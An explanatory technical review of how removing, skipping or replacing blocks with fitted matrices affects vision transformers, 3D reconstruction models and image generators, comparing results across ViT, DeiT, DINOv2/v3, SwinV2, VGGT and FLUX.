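| DeiT-S | 11 (last) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
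| DINOv2-B (74.5%) | 1 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 6 | 45.7 | 1.5 |
| ViT-L (78.6%) | 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| ViT-L | 22 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ViT-L | 23 (last) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Skipping block 6 of DINOv2-B does far more damage than replacing it with a matrix. The block evidently makes a large change that later blocks rely on, but a matrix can imitate nearly all of it. A block that is easy to replace therefore isn't always harmless to skip, even in the middle of a network. The other blocks can learn to compensate for a missing one, though. Skipping block 3 of the same model reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 87.5% to 47.5% with a new classifier. After 20 epochs of training the whole damaged network, accuracy reached 91.6%, compared with 92.9% for an intact network with the same training.

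Skipping a block is equivalent to setting T to the identity matrix, so the fitted matrix can't have a larger squared error than a skip on the 500 images. It can still give lower accuracy, as it did for block 1 of DeiT-S. Fitting on 4,000 images didn't produce a good matrix for that block either. More complicated replacements also helped little. In ViT-L, replacing block 22 with a small MLP gave 74.2%, and adding a skip connection to the MLP gave 77.1%, the same as the matrix. The researchers trained these MLPs for only 300 steps. Like the matrix, the MLPs process each token separately, so they can't replace attention.

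ViT-B with its original classifier lost 1.3 points under the least harmful matrix replacement, compared with 7 points when Viespoli and Nanni skipped one block of the same published model. Skipping a different block might have caused a smaller loss.

### Six depth profiles

The next table shows the ImageNet accuracy lost, in points, from replacing the easiest and hardest block in each model, with block numbers in brackets. The DINOv2 models have no frozen-head results because the versions used came without an ImageNet classifier.

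| Model | Retrained head: easiest | Retrained head: hardest | Frozen head: easiest | Frozen head: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1.8 (4) | 14.2 (11) | 1.6 (4) | 47.0 (11) |
| ViT-B | 1.5 (3) | 9.2 (11) | 1.3 (3) | 19.8 (11) |
| DeiT-S | 0.7 (3) | 11.5 (1) | 0.9 (3) | 13.1 (1) |
| DeiT-B | 0.5 (5) | 6.5 (10) | 0.8 (5) | 10.0 (10) |
| DINOv2-S | 1.9 (4) | 17.0 (11) | – | – |
| DINOv2-B | 0.7 (4) | 17.6 (8) | – | – |

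The easiest block to replace is always the fourth, fifth or sixth of twelve (blocks 3, 4 and 5, counting from zero). In language models, the most expendable blocks tend to be somewhat after the middle, although most of those tests involved skipping blocks rather than replacing them.

The block that is hardest to replace varies much more between models. Only the two ViT models have the U-shaped profile usually reported for language models. With a retrained head, ViT-S lost 8.3 points at block 1, about 2 points at blocks 3 to 5 and 14.2 at block 11. In DINOv2-S the hardest blocks to replace were at the end, and in DeiT-S they were at the start. DINOv2-B had an isolated spike at block 8, losing 17.6 points there compared with 4.6 at block 9 and 10.5 at block 11. The paper notes the spike but doesn't explain it.

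They also write that DeiT models are most sensitive to changes in their earliest blocks and least sensitive in their latest. On ImageNet this is wrong for DeiT-B, where replacing any one of the last four blocks caused the largest accuracy losses, 3.7 to 6.5 points with a retrained head. It is roughly right for DeiT-S. In the block-by-block analysis, replacing one of its late blocks lowered accuracy by about 1.4 to 1.5 points, twice the loss for block 3 but far less than for block 1. The main results give a loss of only 0.1 points for its last block, which would be the smallest of all. The statement fits CIFAR-100 better, where block 10 was the easiest to replace in both DeiT models, and replacing it even raised DeiT-S's accuracy by about half a point.

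On ImageNet, the easiest and hardest blocks to replace are the same with both classifiers in all four models that have results for both. The dataset makes more difference. The easiest block on CIFAR-100 differs from the easiest on ImageNet in all six models, and the hardest block differs in ViT-B and DeiT-B. The researchers nevertheless say that each model's easiest and hardest blocks stay the same whichever dataset or classifier they use. They do acknowledge that block 10 of DeiT-B is the easiest to replace on CIFAR-100 and the hardest on ImageNet, and suggest that DeiT-B's late blocks hold features specific to ImageNet. The same may be true of ViT-B, whose block 10 was also the easiest to replace on CIFAR-100.

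Architecture also cannot explain the differences between the Base models, although *TOAST* proposes that it does. Viespoli and Nanni point out that DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B and differs only in how it was trained. ViT-B was trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, while DeiT-B was trained on ImageNet alone, with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and regularisation. Some difference in training must explain why, with a frozen head, replacing the worst block lowers ViT-B's accuracy twice as much as DeiT-B's.

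### How much late damage is a mismatch with the classifier

With its original classifier, ViT-S lost 47.0 points when a matrix replaced its last block. With a new classifier it lost 14.2. The gap suggests that much of the damage is a mismatch with the old classifier. But the two losses start from different baselines, because five epochs of training produced a worse classifier than the original. Subtracting each loss from its own baseline gives the accuracies that remained:

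| Model and replaced block | Original head: intact → replaced | New head: intact → replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, block 11 | 79.9% → 32.9% | 73.2% → 59.0% |
| ViT-B, block 11 | 80.3% → 60.5% | 77.0% → 67.8% |
| DeiT-B, block 10 | 80.2% → 70.2% | 77.7% → 71.3% |
| DeiT-S, block 1 | 77.1% → 64.0% | 73.9% → 62.5% |

In the damaged ViT-S, the new classifier was 26 points more accurate than the old one, despite being almost 7 points less accurate on the intact network. Mismatch is therefore responsible for at least 26 of the 47 points, and for about 33 if the new classifier's weaker training lowered its accuracy as much on the damaged network as on the intact one. So between 55% and 70% of the late damage to ViT-S comes from the mismatch. A separate table of ViT-S results lists 63.9% instead of 59.0% for the same replacement. If that figure is right, the mismatch is larger, and with a new classifier,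 replacing block 10 does more damage than replacing block 11.

For the last block, the retrained-head test mainly measures how well a linear classifier could have recognised the image one block earlier. Only a normalisation stands between the replacement matrix and the classifier, and a linear classifier can absorb a matrix in front of it, since multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying by their product. Replacing the last block with a matrix should therefore give about the same result as skipping it, and the results for DeiT-S and ViT-L confirm this. In ViT-S, the classifier is 9 to 14 points less accurate one block earlier, and this difference is the last block's real contribution.

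When block 1 of DeiT-S was replaced, by contrast, the new classifier did slightly worse than the original, so there was no mismatch for it to correct. Later blocks probably turn vectors disturbed early on back into roughly the usual kind, much as disturbed tokens in DINOv2 tended to return to their original paths. The later the disturbance, the fewer blocks remain to do this. With the original classifier, ViT-S lost 14.0 points when block 9 was replaced, 23.5 for block 10 and 47.0 for block 11.

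A version of CLIP shows the same weakness. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of written class descriptions, so there is no classifier to retrain. The researchers replaced blocks only in the image half of the model, fitting each matrix on 3,000 images. Replacing only block 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.2% to 66.4%. Accuracy fell to 57.9% when they replaced only block 1, and to 22.6% when they replaced only the last block.

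These results are hard to reconcile with the 2021 skips, in which removing the last block did no unusual harm even with the original classifier. The models were trained differently, which may be enough to explain the discrepancy. The matrix may also cause some of the damage. The same matrix is applied to the class token and the patches, and the best compromise for all of them could move the class token in a direction that the classifier handles poorly. A plain skip would leave that token unchanged. Testing ViT-S with its original classifier after skipping the last block would help separate these explanations, but the published frozen-head results cover only matrix replacements.

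### Classification and segmentation

If the late blocks of a class-token model mainly contribute to that token, replacing the last one should harm segmentation less than classification. The researchers replaced single blocks in ViT-S and DINOv2-B, then trained a new segmentation head on SceneParse150, a dataset of scenes with labelled regions. The scores again measure overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

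Replacing the last block of ViT-S lowered its segmentation score only from 31 to 30, which tied for the smallest loss. Replacing block 1 lowered it to 27, the largest loss. For classification with a new head, the last block had mattered more than block 1. The class-token account predicts this difference between the tasks. A mismatch with an old head can't explain it, since both tasks had new heads.

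In DINOv2-B, which was also trained to produce good patch tokens, replacing the last block lowered the segmentation score from 29 to 27, while replacing any one of blocks 1 to 7 did not change the reported score. The largest drop, to 26, again came from replacing block 8. The scores are rounded to whole points, so the small differences are uncertain, but the difference between the early and late blocks of ViT-S is probably real.

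### The same test on a text model

Researchers had already used matrices to bypass layers in language models. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) uses them to estimate the final layer's vectors from those in a middle layer. These estimates are far better than using the middle vectors unchanged, much as a matrix usually does better than a skip in DINOv2. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* replaces only the attention sublayers, again with linear estimates.

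Cannistraci and colleagues applied their method to ModernBERT-Base, a 22-block text model that, like BERT and ViT, lets every token attend in both directions. They used the model to sort news stories from the AG News dataset into four topics, with a new classifier after each replacement. The intact model was right 88% of the time. With one block replaced, accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%, and replacing the last block lowered it by only about one percentage point.

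Three of the worst results came from blocks 10, 11 and 14, in the middle of the network, which is the opposite of the usual pattern for language models. But accuracy at those three blocks varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. Replacing the last ten blocks at once gave 81% accuracy, about the same as the worst single replacement, so the differences between single blocks are probably mostly noise.

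The task may be too easy to reveal differences between blocks. ViT-S looks just as tolerant on MNIST's handwritten digits, where replacing any one block left its accuracy between 94.8% and 95.7%, compared with 95.6% for the intact model. The same network lost up to 14 points on ImageNet.

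## Removing many blocks from deep and hierarchical vision models

The damage from removing one block doesn't reliably predict the damage from removing ten, because each removal changes the input of every later block. Viespoli and Nanni removed increasing numbers of blocks and sublayers from five trained vision models, without replacing them with a matrix. Removing four of 12 blocks ruined one model's performance, but removing ten of 40 barely affected another.

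### Choosing what to remove

Viespoli and Nanni took their method from LLM-Drop, which compared removing attention, MLPs and whole blocks in language models. Both score the importance of a block or sublayer as 1 minus the cosine between the stream before it and the stream after it. Viespoli and Nanni averaged the cosine over every token of 512 unlabelled images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They scored the intact network once, then removed the n lowest-scoring blocks or sublayers, wherever they were in the network.

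This average, like the 2021 correlations over all tokens, barely reflects the class token. If a block in ViT-B rotated that token by 90 degrees, the block's score would rise by only about 0.005.

They compared four schemes. Block Drop removes whole blocks. Attention Drop and MLP Drop each remove one kind of sublayer. Joint Layer Drop ranks all the sublayers together, so it can remove the attention sublayer from one block and the MLP from another.

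| Model | Blocks | Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 12 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 80.3% |
| DeiT-B | 12 | ImageNet only, with heavy augmentation | 81.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 24, in stages of 2, 2, 18 and 2 | ImageNet | 84.7% |
| DINOv3-L | 24 | No labels, distilled from a much larger model | No classifier |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 142 million images without labels | 86.5% |

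SwinV2 is the only hierarchical model of the five. Its first patch-merging layer turns a 64 by 64 grid of tokens with 128 numbers each into a 32 by 32 grid with 256 numbers each. Without that layer, the second stage would receive four times as many tokens as it should, each with half as many numbers as required, so all three merging layers had to stay. Viespoli and Nanni also rejected LLM-Drop's option of removing a single unbroken run of blocks, because the run could cross a merging layer.

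### Results with the original classifiers

The table shows ImageNet accuracy after whole blocks were removed, with the percentage of the original accuracy in brackets. Each row compares removals of a similar share of each network, not an equal number of blocks.

| Share removed | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DINOv2-Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10% | 73.2% (91) | 81.4% (99) | 86.5% (100) |
| 17–20% | 59.6% (74) | 79.2% (97) | 85.7% (99) |
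| 25–30% | 36.9% (46) | 77.5% (95) | 81.1% (94) |
| 33% | 3.3% (4) | 72.2% (88) | – |
| 40–42% | – | 67.8% (83) | 65.1% (75) |

Removing four blocks made ViT-B almost useless. DeiT-B tolerated about twice as many removals. Its accuracy fell to 38.5% after six, close to ViT-B's after three. DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten blocks. With eight removed, it processed images 24% faster and used about 20% less energy per image.

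DINOv2-Giant tolerates the removal of far more blocks than DeiT-B, but much of this apparent advantage comes from each block being a smaller part of the deeper model. The two are similarly tolerant when the same share of each network is removed, and DeiT-B did better once about 40% was removed.

SwinV2's accuracy began to fall after only a few whole blocks were removed. Removing sublayers did less harm. The model kept 96.2% of its accuracy without eight attention sublayers and 84.7% without 16 sublayers chosen jointly.

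The first ten blocks removed from DINOv2-Giant were blocks 2 to 10 and block 38, counting from zero. The model could therefore lose most of its first quarter with little effect, whereas the expendable blocks in language models are usually past the middle. However, small differences in score decided the order of removal, because every block except the first and last had a cosine similarity between 0.963 and 0.984.

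### Why ViT-B collapsed so quickly

The ranking removed four consecutive blocks just after the middle of ViT-B, in the order 8, 7, 6, 9. The model's first block had the lowest cosine, 0.625, and stayed in place, as it did when Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed blocks at random. Removing blocks seemed to do less harm in their 2021 results, so perhaps removing consecutive blocks is unusually harmful.

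There is some evidence for this in DeiT-B, where the first four blocks removed were 2, 3, 11 and 9. Without them, the model still had 72.2% accuracy. Viespoli and Nanni also tested DeiT-B with *TOAST*, a method that can replace only runs of consecutive blocks. The better of its two ways of choosing four blocks left 58.8% accuracy, even with a fitted matrix in their place.

But removing an unbroken run of blocks cannot explain ViT-B's first 7-point loss, which came from removing a single block. It probably doesn't explain the later collapse either. Accuracy also fell to near zero when Chen and colleagues removed a third of a ViT-B's blocks at random, and four blocks chosen at random from 12 form an unbroken run only about 2% of the time.

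Part of the first loss came from a near tie in the ranking between blocks 8 and 7, which have cosines of 0.884 and 0.883. When Viespoli and Nanni ranked the blocks using 500 ImageNet training images instead, the first removal left 76.1% accuracy rather than 73.2%. Accuracy after three removals was exactly 36.94% with both rankings, so they had almost certainly removed the same three blocks by then. The less harmful first removal must have been block 6 or 7.

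The rest of the gap from the 2021 results probably comes from the different version of ViT-B and the coarse chart. DeiT-B fits the 2021 finding that models trained only on ImageNet tolerate the removal of more blocks, though its training also included stochastic depth.

With blocks 2 and 3 already gone from DeiT-B, removing the last block lowered accuracy by only a further 1.7 points with the original classifier. In *TOAST*, replacing any one of DeiT-B's last four blocks with a matrix lowered accuracy by at least 3.7 points with a new classifier. Some of that loss was therefore probably due to the matrix or the new classifier's brief training, not to the missing block.

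### New classifiers on 12 datasets

Viespoli and Nanni used new classifiers for 12 datasets, which include everyday objects, satellite images, plankton, tree bark, crop pests and medical images. They did not include DeiT-B in this test. The table shows the average accuracy after removing whole blocks.

| Blocks removed | ViT-B | SwinV2-B | DINOv3-L | DINOv2-Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 82.0% |
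| 4 | 77.3% | 81.4% | 77.2% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 65.6% | 82.1% | 57.1% | 82.0% |
| 12 | 14.3% | 80.7% | 53.2% | 81.2% |
| 16 | – | 71.5% | 46.5% | 81.0% |

With four blocks removed, ViT-B scored 3.3% on ImageNet but averaged 77.3% on these tasks. Some of the tasks have only three or four classes, but a linear classifier could reach that average only if the network still retained a great deal of useful information.

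SwinV2's result is more surprising because its average accuracy was slightly higher after it lost 12 blocks, the whole second half of the network except for one merging layer. The first eight blocks removed were 13 to 20, all in the long third stage, and the next four were 12, 21, 22 and 23. The late blocks may mainly hold features for ImageNet's classes, which are not needed for classifying bark and plankton. The decline with the original ImageNet classifier fits this explanation.

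Several damaged models beat their intact versions, but some of these gains are artefacts of training the classifiers for only five epochs. The clearest case is on breast-tissue images with 192 training examples, where the intact DINOv2-Giant's classifier predicted the same class every time and scored 41.7%. Without eight MLPs, the model scored 85.0%. Across all 12 datasets, removing eight MLPs raised DINOv2-Giant's mean accuracy by 5.5 points, but the estimated median gain was only 1.2 points.

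Viespoli and Nanni considered a change of up to 2 points in either direction small enough to ignore. DINOv2-Giant met this standard with four or eight blocks removed. With 12 removed, the estimated median change was almost zero, but the 90% confidence interval ran from −3.6 to +1.4 points, so a loss of more than 2 points was still possible.

### The weakness of DINOv3

DINOv3-L got significantly worse under all four schemes, at every number of removals tested statistically. The estimated median loss ranged from 2.8 points with four MLPs removed to 56.9 with 12 attention sublayers removed. Viespoli and Nanni note that this model was distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger model, which had about 7 billion parameters. They suggest that compressing such a large model into a small one left little spare capacity, but they present this as a hypothesis because they tested only one distilled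 model.

Depth alone cannot explain the weakness, since ViT-L has the same number of blocks and the same vector length as DINOv3-L but lost less accuracy. In *TOAST*, skipping seven of ViT-L's blocks and training a new classifier lowered its accuracy by 15.6 points on ImageNet and 11.9 on CIFAR-100, while DINOv3-L lost an average of 27.9 points with eight blocks removed. The datasets and the choice of blocks differ, but the gap is large.

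The smaller DINOv2 models offer a partial test of the distillation hypothesis, because Meta distilled them from DINOv2-Giant. *TOAST* skipped two blocks of DINOv2-B, and its ImageNet accuracy with a new classifier fell from 74.5% to 13.3%. DINOv2-Giant lost 0.01 points without two blocks, even with its original classifier. This difference fits the hypothesis, but it could also arise because DINOv2-B has only 12 blocks or because *TOAST* did not use a cosine ranking to choose which two to skip.

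The cosine score may also work badly on DINOv3. When Viespoli and Nanni stored the model's weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, the model predicted a single class for every image, whether or not they had removed any layers. They suspect that unusual values inside the network caused this. A few very large values could also distort the ranking. If one of a vector's 1,024 numbers is 100 and the rest have size 1, replacing all the small numbers with unrelated ones of the same size would still leave a cosine of about 0.91 between the old and new vectors. A block could therefore change most of the vector and still appear to do little.

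The published scores for DINOv3 also contradict one another. In the last block, the cosines imply that attention turns the vectors by about 4 degrees and the MLP by about 3, but that the whole block turns them by 82. Two turns that small cannot add up to 82 degrees. DINOv2-Giant has smaller inconsistencies of the same kind in some early blocks. Some of the rankings for these two models may therefore be wrong, and a better ranking might make DINOv3 look less fragile.

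### Ranked against random removal

If the ranking is useful, removing parts by rank should work better than removing the same number at random. Viespoli and Nanni tested this on ViT-B, SwinV2 and DINOv2-Giant, using new classifiers, up to five datasets and three random draws per setting.

On ViT-B, removing four blocks chosen by the ranking lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points, while removing four random blocks lowered it by 13.3. Across ViT-B and SwinV2, the ranking did better than random selection in 23 of 24 comparisons. Removing the consecutive blocks in ViT-B did less harm than removing random sets, which is evidence against the explanation that ViT-B's accuracy collapsed because the removed blocks were consecutive.

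However, the random draws had a one-in-three chance of removing the first block, both when removing four of 12 blocks and when removing eight of SwinV2's 24. Some of the ranking's advantage may come from keeping the first block, which a much simpler rule could also do.

On DINOv2-Giant, the ranking's average advantage was 2.1 points and not statistically significant. Without the crop-pest dataset, where a single validation image changes the result by 2.5 points, the average advantage falls to about 0.2 points. When 16 blocks were removed, random choices did better than the ranking on both datasets tested. Viespoli and Nanni conclude that redundancy is spread widely in this model, so the number of blocks removed matters more than which ones. That fits the narrow range of the model's scores.

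### Whole blocks against sublayers

With its original classifier, DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its accuracy without ten blocks, but only 89.5% without ten MLPs and 83.7% without ten attention sublayers. Removing whole blocks did less harm even though it removed twice as many sublayers. Viespoli and Nanni contrast this with language models, where LLM-Drop had found whole-block removal to be among the most harmful schemes.

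The position of the removed parts is a serious confound. Nine of the ten removed blocks were among the network's first 11, while the ten attention sublayers and ten MLPs all came from blocks 30 to 39. The class token in DINOv2-Giant changes direction most sharply near the end, and removing the last ten attention sublayers stops it from receiving information from the patches during that change. Block Drop removed only one of those sublayers.

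The random draws are a fairer comparison because they do not favour early or late positions. With new classifiers, the average accuracy over five datasets was 87.8% after removing eight random blocks, 88.0% after removing eight random MLPs and 87.5% after removing eight random sublayers of either kind. Removing whole blocks no longer had a large advantage, but it still did no noticeable extra harm, even though it removed twice as many sublayers.

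ViT-B also allows a fairly close comparison, because its first eight attention removals were in blocks 3 to 10 and its first eight block removals were blocks 3 to 9 and 11. With new classifiers, it averaged 65.6% without the blocks but 60.4% without the attention sublayers alone. Unlike in the random removals of 2021, the MLPs that ran without their attention apparently did more harm than good. The inference that a block's two halves depend little on each other therefore looks less secure when many neighbouring blocks lose their attention.

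Nor is the pattern unique to vision. He and colleagues found that Mistral-7B also did worse without eight MLPs than without eight whole blocks.

### Attention or MLPs

In the language models tested with LLM-Drop, attention layers were consistently safer to remove than MLPs. Viespoli and Nanni report that in vision, the safer choice depends on the model. Their joint ranking of attention layers and MLPs for removal began with attention in DINOv2-Giant and SwinV2 but with MLPs in ViT-B and DeiT-B. In DeiT-B, 11 of the 12 MLPs came before any attention layer.

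But a low score does not guarantee that removing a sublayer is safe. In DINOv2-Giant, the joint ranking chose attention first, yet removing the last ten attention sublayers hurt ImageNet accuracy more than removing the last ten MLPs. The results with new classifiers are more consistent than the scores:

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 79.3% | 60.4% | 76.1% |
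| SwinV2-B | 80.0% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| DINOv3-L | 84.9% | 41.4% | 55.8% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 82.0% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

Removing attention did more harm, or brought a smaller gain, than removing MLPs in all four models. This was also true at four and 12 removals, and the estimated medians show the same pattern, so the failed breast-tissue classifier does not explain the result. This measure supports the 2021 finding that vision transformers need their attention more than their MLPs. Models differ much more in which type of sublayer looks redundant than in which type is safer to remove.

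Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers* that removing a single attention sublayer from DeiT-S usually lowered accuracy by less than 5% before any retraining. They warn against concluding from this that many sublayers can be removed, because each removal further reduces the network's ability to move information between tokens.

They also removed the nonlinear step inside single MLPs while keeping the two matrices around it. In most blocks, this left DeiT-S with 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing. Without the nonlinear step, the MLP adds an update very different from those the later blocks received in training, whereas bypassing the MLP only takes its update away. After ten epochs of retraining, the networks without the nonlinear step recovered to about the same accuracy as those without attention.

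### Depth, size or training

After four removals, ViT-B scores 3.3% and DeiT-B scores 72.2%. The two models share one architecture, so the gap must come from their training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the similarity between layers of a single ViT-B design also changed with the training method.

Training does not fully explain how well a model tolerates block removal, since DINOv2-B and DINOv2-Giant come from the same family and differ enormously in tolerance. But the Giant has more than three times as many blocks and vectors twice as long, and unlike DINOv2-B it was not distilled from a larger model, so comparing the two cannot show whether depth, width or distillation causes the difference. SwinV2 and DINOv3-L have the same number of blocks and behave very differently, but their architectures and training differ too.

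These confounds also affect the contrast with language models. ViT-B has 12 blocks and about 86 million parameters, whereas the models in LLM-Drop have between 32 and 80 blocks and at least 7 billion parameters. The closest match is between DINOv2-Giant and Llama-2-13B, which both have 40 blocks. With eight blocks removed, DINOv2-Giant kept 99% of its ImageNet accuracy, while Llama-2-13B kept 89% of its score on multiple-choice questions. The vision model tolerated the removal better, despite being about a twelfth of the size. The tasks are too different to show that vision models are more tolerant in general, but the fragility of ViT-B is clearly not typical of all vision transformers.

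## Skipping layers in models that output 3D geometry or images

Most of the vision models described so far classify images. Other vision transformers reconstruct a scene in 3D or generate an image, so they need a usable result at every patch. These models do not all follow the usual pattern of sensitivity to skipped layers at different depths. In three reconstruction models, the part after the image encoder still works without many of its early blocks but is most sensitive to skipping blocks across its middle. Image generators fail without their first blocks, and some also depend on a few intermediate blocks.

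### Every gap in three reconstruction models

Zhang and colleagues tested three models, VGGT, π³ and VGGT-Ω. Each takes several photographs of a place and estimates, in a single pass, the cameras' positions and directions and the 3D shape of the visible surfaces. An image encoder, which is a pretrained vision transformer, first turns each photograph into tokens. An aggregator then combines information from the photographs. In some of its blocks, tokens attend only to tokens from the same photograph, and in others they attend to tokens from all the photographs. Prediction heads use the aggregator's output to estimate the cameras' positions and directions and the surfaces' shape. The aggregator has 48 blocks in VGGT and VGGT-Ω and 36 in π³.

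The researchers left the encoder and heads intact and bypassed every run of consecutive aggregator blocks, one run at a time. A stack of L blocks contains L(L + 1)/2 such runs, which is 1,176 for each of the two 48-block models and 666 for the 36-block model, so there were 3,018 modified versions in total. The researchers tested these on 30-frame sequences from two indoor datasets (ScanNet and 7Scenes) and two driving datasets (nuScenes and Waymo). They used four measures to score the cameras' positions and rotations, and three to compare the reconstructed surfaces with the real ones.

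To combine metres and degrees, they calculated the damage from removing a run I as

D(I) = average over the measures of [P_m(without I) − P_m(intact)] / α_m,

where P_m is the model's average error on measure m and α_m is the largest change in that error caused by removing any run. A score near zero therefore means little damage compared with the worst case, which is not necessarily little damage in metres.

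They plotted the scores on a map, with the first block of each skipped run on one axis and the last block on the other. Runs of equal length lie along a diagonal, so the map separates the effect of a run's position from that of its length. Damage was low in a broad early region, even for long runs, and in a narrow late region, but only for short runs. Skipping runs that crossed the blocks between these regions consistently did more damage.

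The pattern appeared in all three models, indoors and outdoors, and for both cameras and surfaces. It was much more stable than in the language models of Kim and colleagues, where changing the objective changed which blocks were selected. The three models are related, so they do not confirm the pattern independently, but their differences rule out some explanations. π³ has no camera or register tokens, so the pattern does not require them. VGGT-Ω uses DINOv3 as its encoder instead of DINOv2, so the pattern does not depend on DINOv2's particular features. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest tracking the pattern during training.

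The aggregator comes after the encoder, so its early blocks are not early in the whole network. With an encoder the size of DINOv2 Large, which has 24 blocks, the first block of a 48-block aggregator is the 25th of 72. The broad tolerant region would then begin a third of the way through the network, roughly where a tolerant middle might begin. The aggregator's midpoint would be two thirds of the way through, where studies of language models often find redundancy, so counting from the encoder removes only part of the disagreement. The tests also provide no evidence about the network's first blocks, because the encoder stayed in place.

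The late region was slightly broader for camera measures than for surface measures, so skipping late blocks disturbed the surfaces a little sooner. Late changes to the patch tokens matter little in a classifier that reads only its class token. These models produce surfaces from the patch tokens, so improving those tokens in late blocks can still reduce the training loss.

### When damage adds up

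The two regions suggest removing one run from each. But a 48-block aggregator offers 213,052 ways to remove one run or two separate runs, too many to test. Zhang and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the identity

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B | A),

where D(B | A) is the extra damage from removing run B when run A is already missing. If that extra damage is close to D(B), the damage from removing B alone, then the 1,176 single-run scores are enough to estimate every pair.

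When A was a short run well inside the early region, the two quantities differed by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, and their correlation was at least 0.97. When A was long enough to reach the region's edge, the average difference rose to 0.12 to 0.17, and parts of the late region became harder to remove.

Some of this agreement is expected, because if removing A barely affects the model, removing B afterwards should do about as much damage as before. But two groups of blocks could also compensate for each other's removal, so that the model works without either one but not without both. The near-additive scores are evidence against this for short early gaps, and suggest that the missing early updates hardly affect the later blocks. The poorer match for long gaps shows that this independence weakens as more blocks are removed.

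The shortcut reduced the search on VGGT to about 17 hours on one graphics processor. When more layers were removed, taking out two runs of layers generally did less damage than taking out one.

Another method, which needed less computation, compared the vectors entering and leaving each run of layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotations and overall changes of scale. On VGGT-Ω, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the measured damage. Cosine similarity gave a slightly higher correlation but larger errors in the size of the damage, which matter when the scores of two runs are added together. Similarity generally predicted the damage poorly when calculated from only the patches or only the special tokens (the camera and register tokens).

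### One repair matrix or two

After removing a run, Zhang and colleagues put a fitted matrix in its place, much as *TOAST* does. *TOAST* uses the same matrix for every token, and the new study shows what that sharing costs. Let T_s be the best matrix for the special tokens and T_p the best one for the patches. Compared with using both, the best shared matrix increases the average squared error by

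tr[Δᵀ(Q_s⁻¹ + Q_p⁻¹)⁻¹Δ], with Δ = T_s − T_p.

Each Q is the average of xᵀx over one type of token, multiplied by that type's weight in the fit, where x is a token's input as a row vector. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The extra error is zero only if the two best matrices are identical.

The formula is easiest to interpret when both token types have the same average xᵀx. Let g be the average squared difference between the outputs of T_s and T_p, and let w_s and w_p be the two weights, which sum to one. In this case, the shared matrix adds w_p²·g to the error on special tokens and w_s²·g to the error on patches.

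In a ViT with one class token and 196 patches, weighting every token equally gives the class token an extra error of 99% of g, while the average extra error over all tokens is 0.5% of g. A matrix can therefore fit almost perfectly on average and still give the classifier a badly wrong vector. This supports the suspicion that the matrix caused some of the damage when *TOAST* replaced the last blocks. Giving the class token the same total weight as all the patches together would not solve the problem, because both types would still have an extra error of a quarter of g.

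There is much less data for fitting a separate matrix for the special tokens, because VGGT has only five of them per photograph and VGGT-Ω has 17. The researchers therefore went back to the shared matrix whenever the special-token matrix looked unreliable. With this safeguard, separate matrices improved the repair in nearly all the settings tested.

For the final models, they chose the blocks and fitted the matrices using 50 scenes from each dataset, except for 7Scenes, where they used the official split. They then tested the models on other scenes from the same four datasets. The table shows average errors before and after removal and repair. Surface error is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the reconstructed points are from the real surfaces and how far the real surfaces are from the reconstructed points.

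| Model | Blocks removed | Camera position | Camera rotation | Surface error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 18 of 48 | 0.31 → 0.33 m | 9.99° → 9.07° | 1.11 → 1.11 m |
| π³ | 16 of 36 | 0.36 → 0.37 m | 10.59° → 10.92° | 1.18 → 1.20 m |
| VGGT | 10 of 48 | 0.90 → 1.12 m | 9.90° → 12.05° | 1.12 → 1.13 m |

π³ lost 44% of its aggregator blocks with little change in these errors, and it ran in 31% less time. VGGT lost only 21% of its blocks, yet both camera errors in the table rose by more than a fifth. In a separate test, matrices fitted on ScanNet and nuScenes also worked on 7Scenes and Waymo, so the repair does not depend on having seen the same dataset.

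These results come from repaired models, so they overstate how well the originals tolerate a plain skip. But the matrices cannot carry information between photographs, so the remaining blocks must have provided nearly all the exchange that VGGT-Ω and π³ needed.

### One block at a time in image generators

An image generator such as FLUX.1-dev takes several steps to turn random noise into a picture that matches a written description. At each step, a diffusion transformer processes text and image tokens together and estimates how the noisy picture should change. Skipping one of the transformer's blocks removes it from every step.

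Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, skipped each of FLUX's 57 blocks in turn. They wanted to know which blocks to use for editing pictures. They generated pictures from 64 descriptions in 15 steps, using the same starting noise with and without the block, and defined

vitality(ℓ) = 1 − average similarity between the intact model's pictures and those made without block ℓ.

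The similarity score came from DINOv2's features. The researchers called the blocks with the highest scores "vital".

In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, Avrahami and colleagues list ten vital blocks, counting from zero: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Without block 0, the model produced only noise. Skipping block 18 changed the layout of the picture and the identity of its subject, while skipping block 56, the last one, changed textures and fine details. Skipping block 5 or 52 changed the picture only slightly.

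They concluded that vital blocks are spread through the network, with no simple relation between position and importance. But their list fits the usual pattern of a tolerant middle better than this conclusion suggests. All of the first three blocks and three of the last four are vital, but only four of the 50 in between are. Two of those four, blocks 25 and 28, depend on the similarity measure used. With CLIP's features, blocks 3 and 4 are vital instead, and with LPIPS, another measure of visual similarity, blocks 4 and 6 are. Blocks 17 and 18 are vital under all four measures tested, so they are a real exception to a uniformly tolerant middle.

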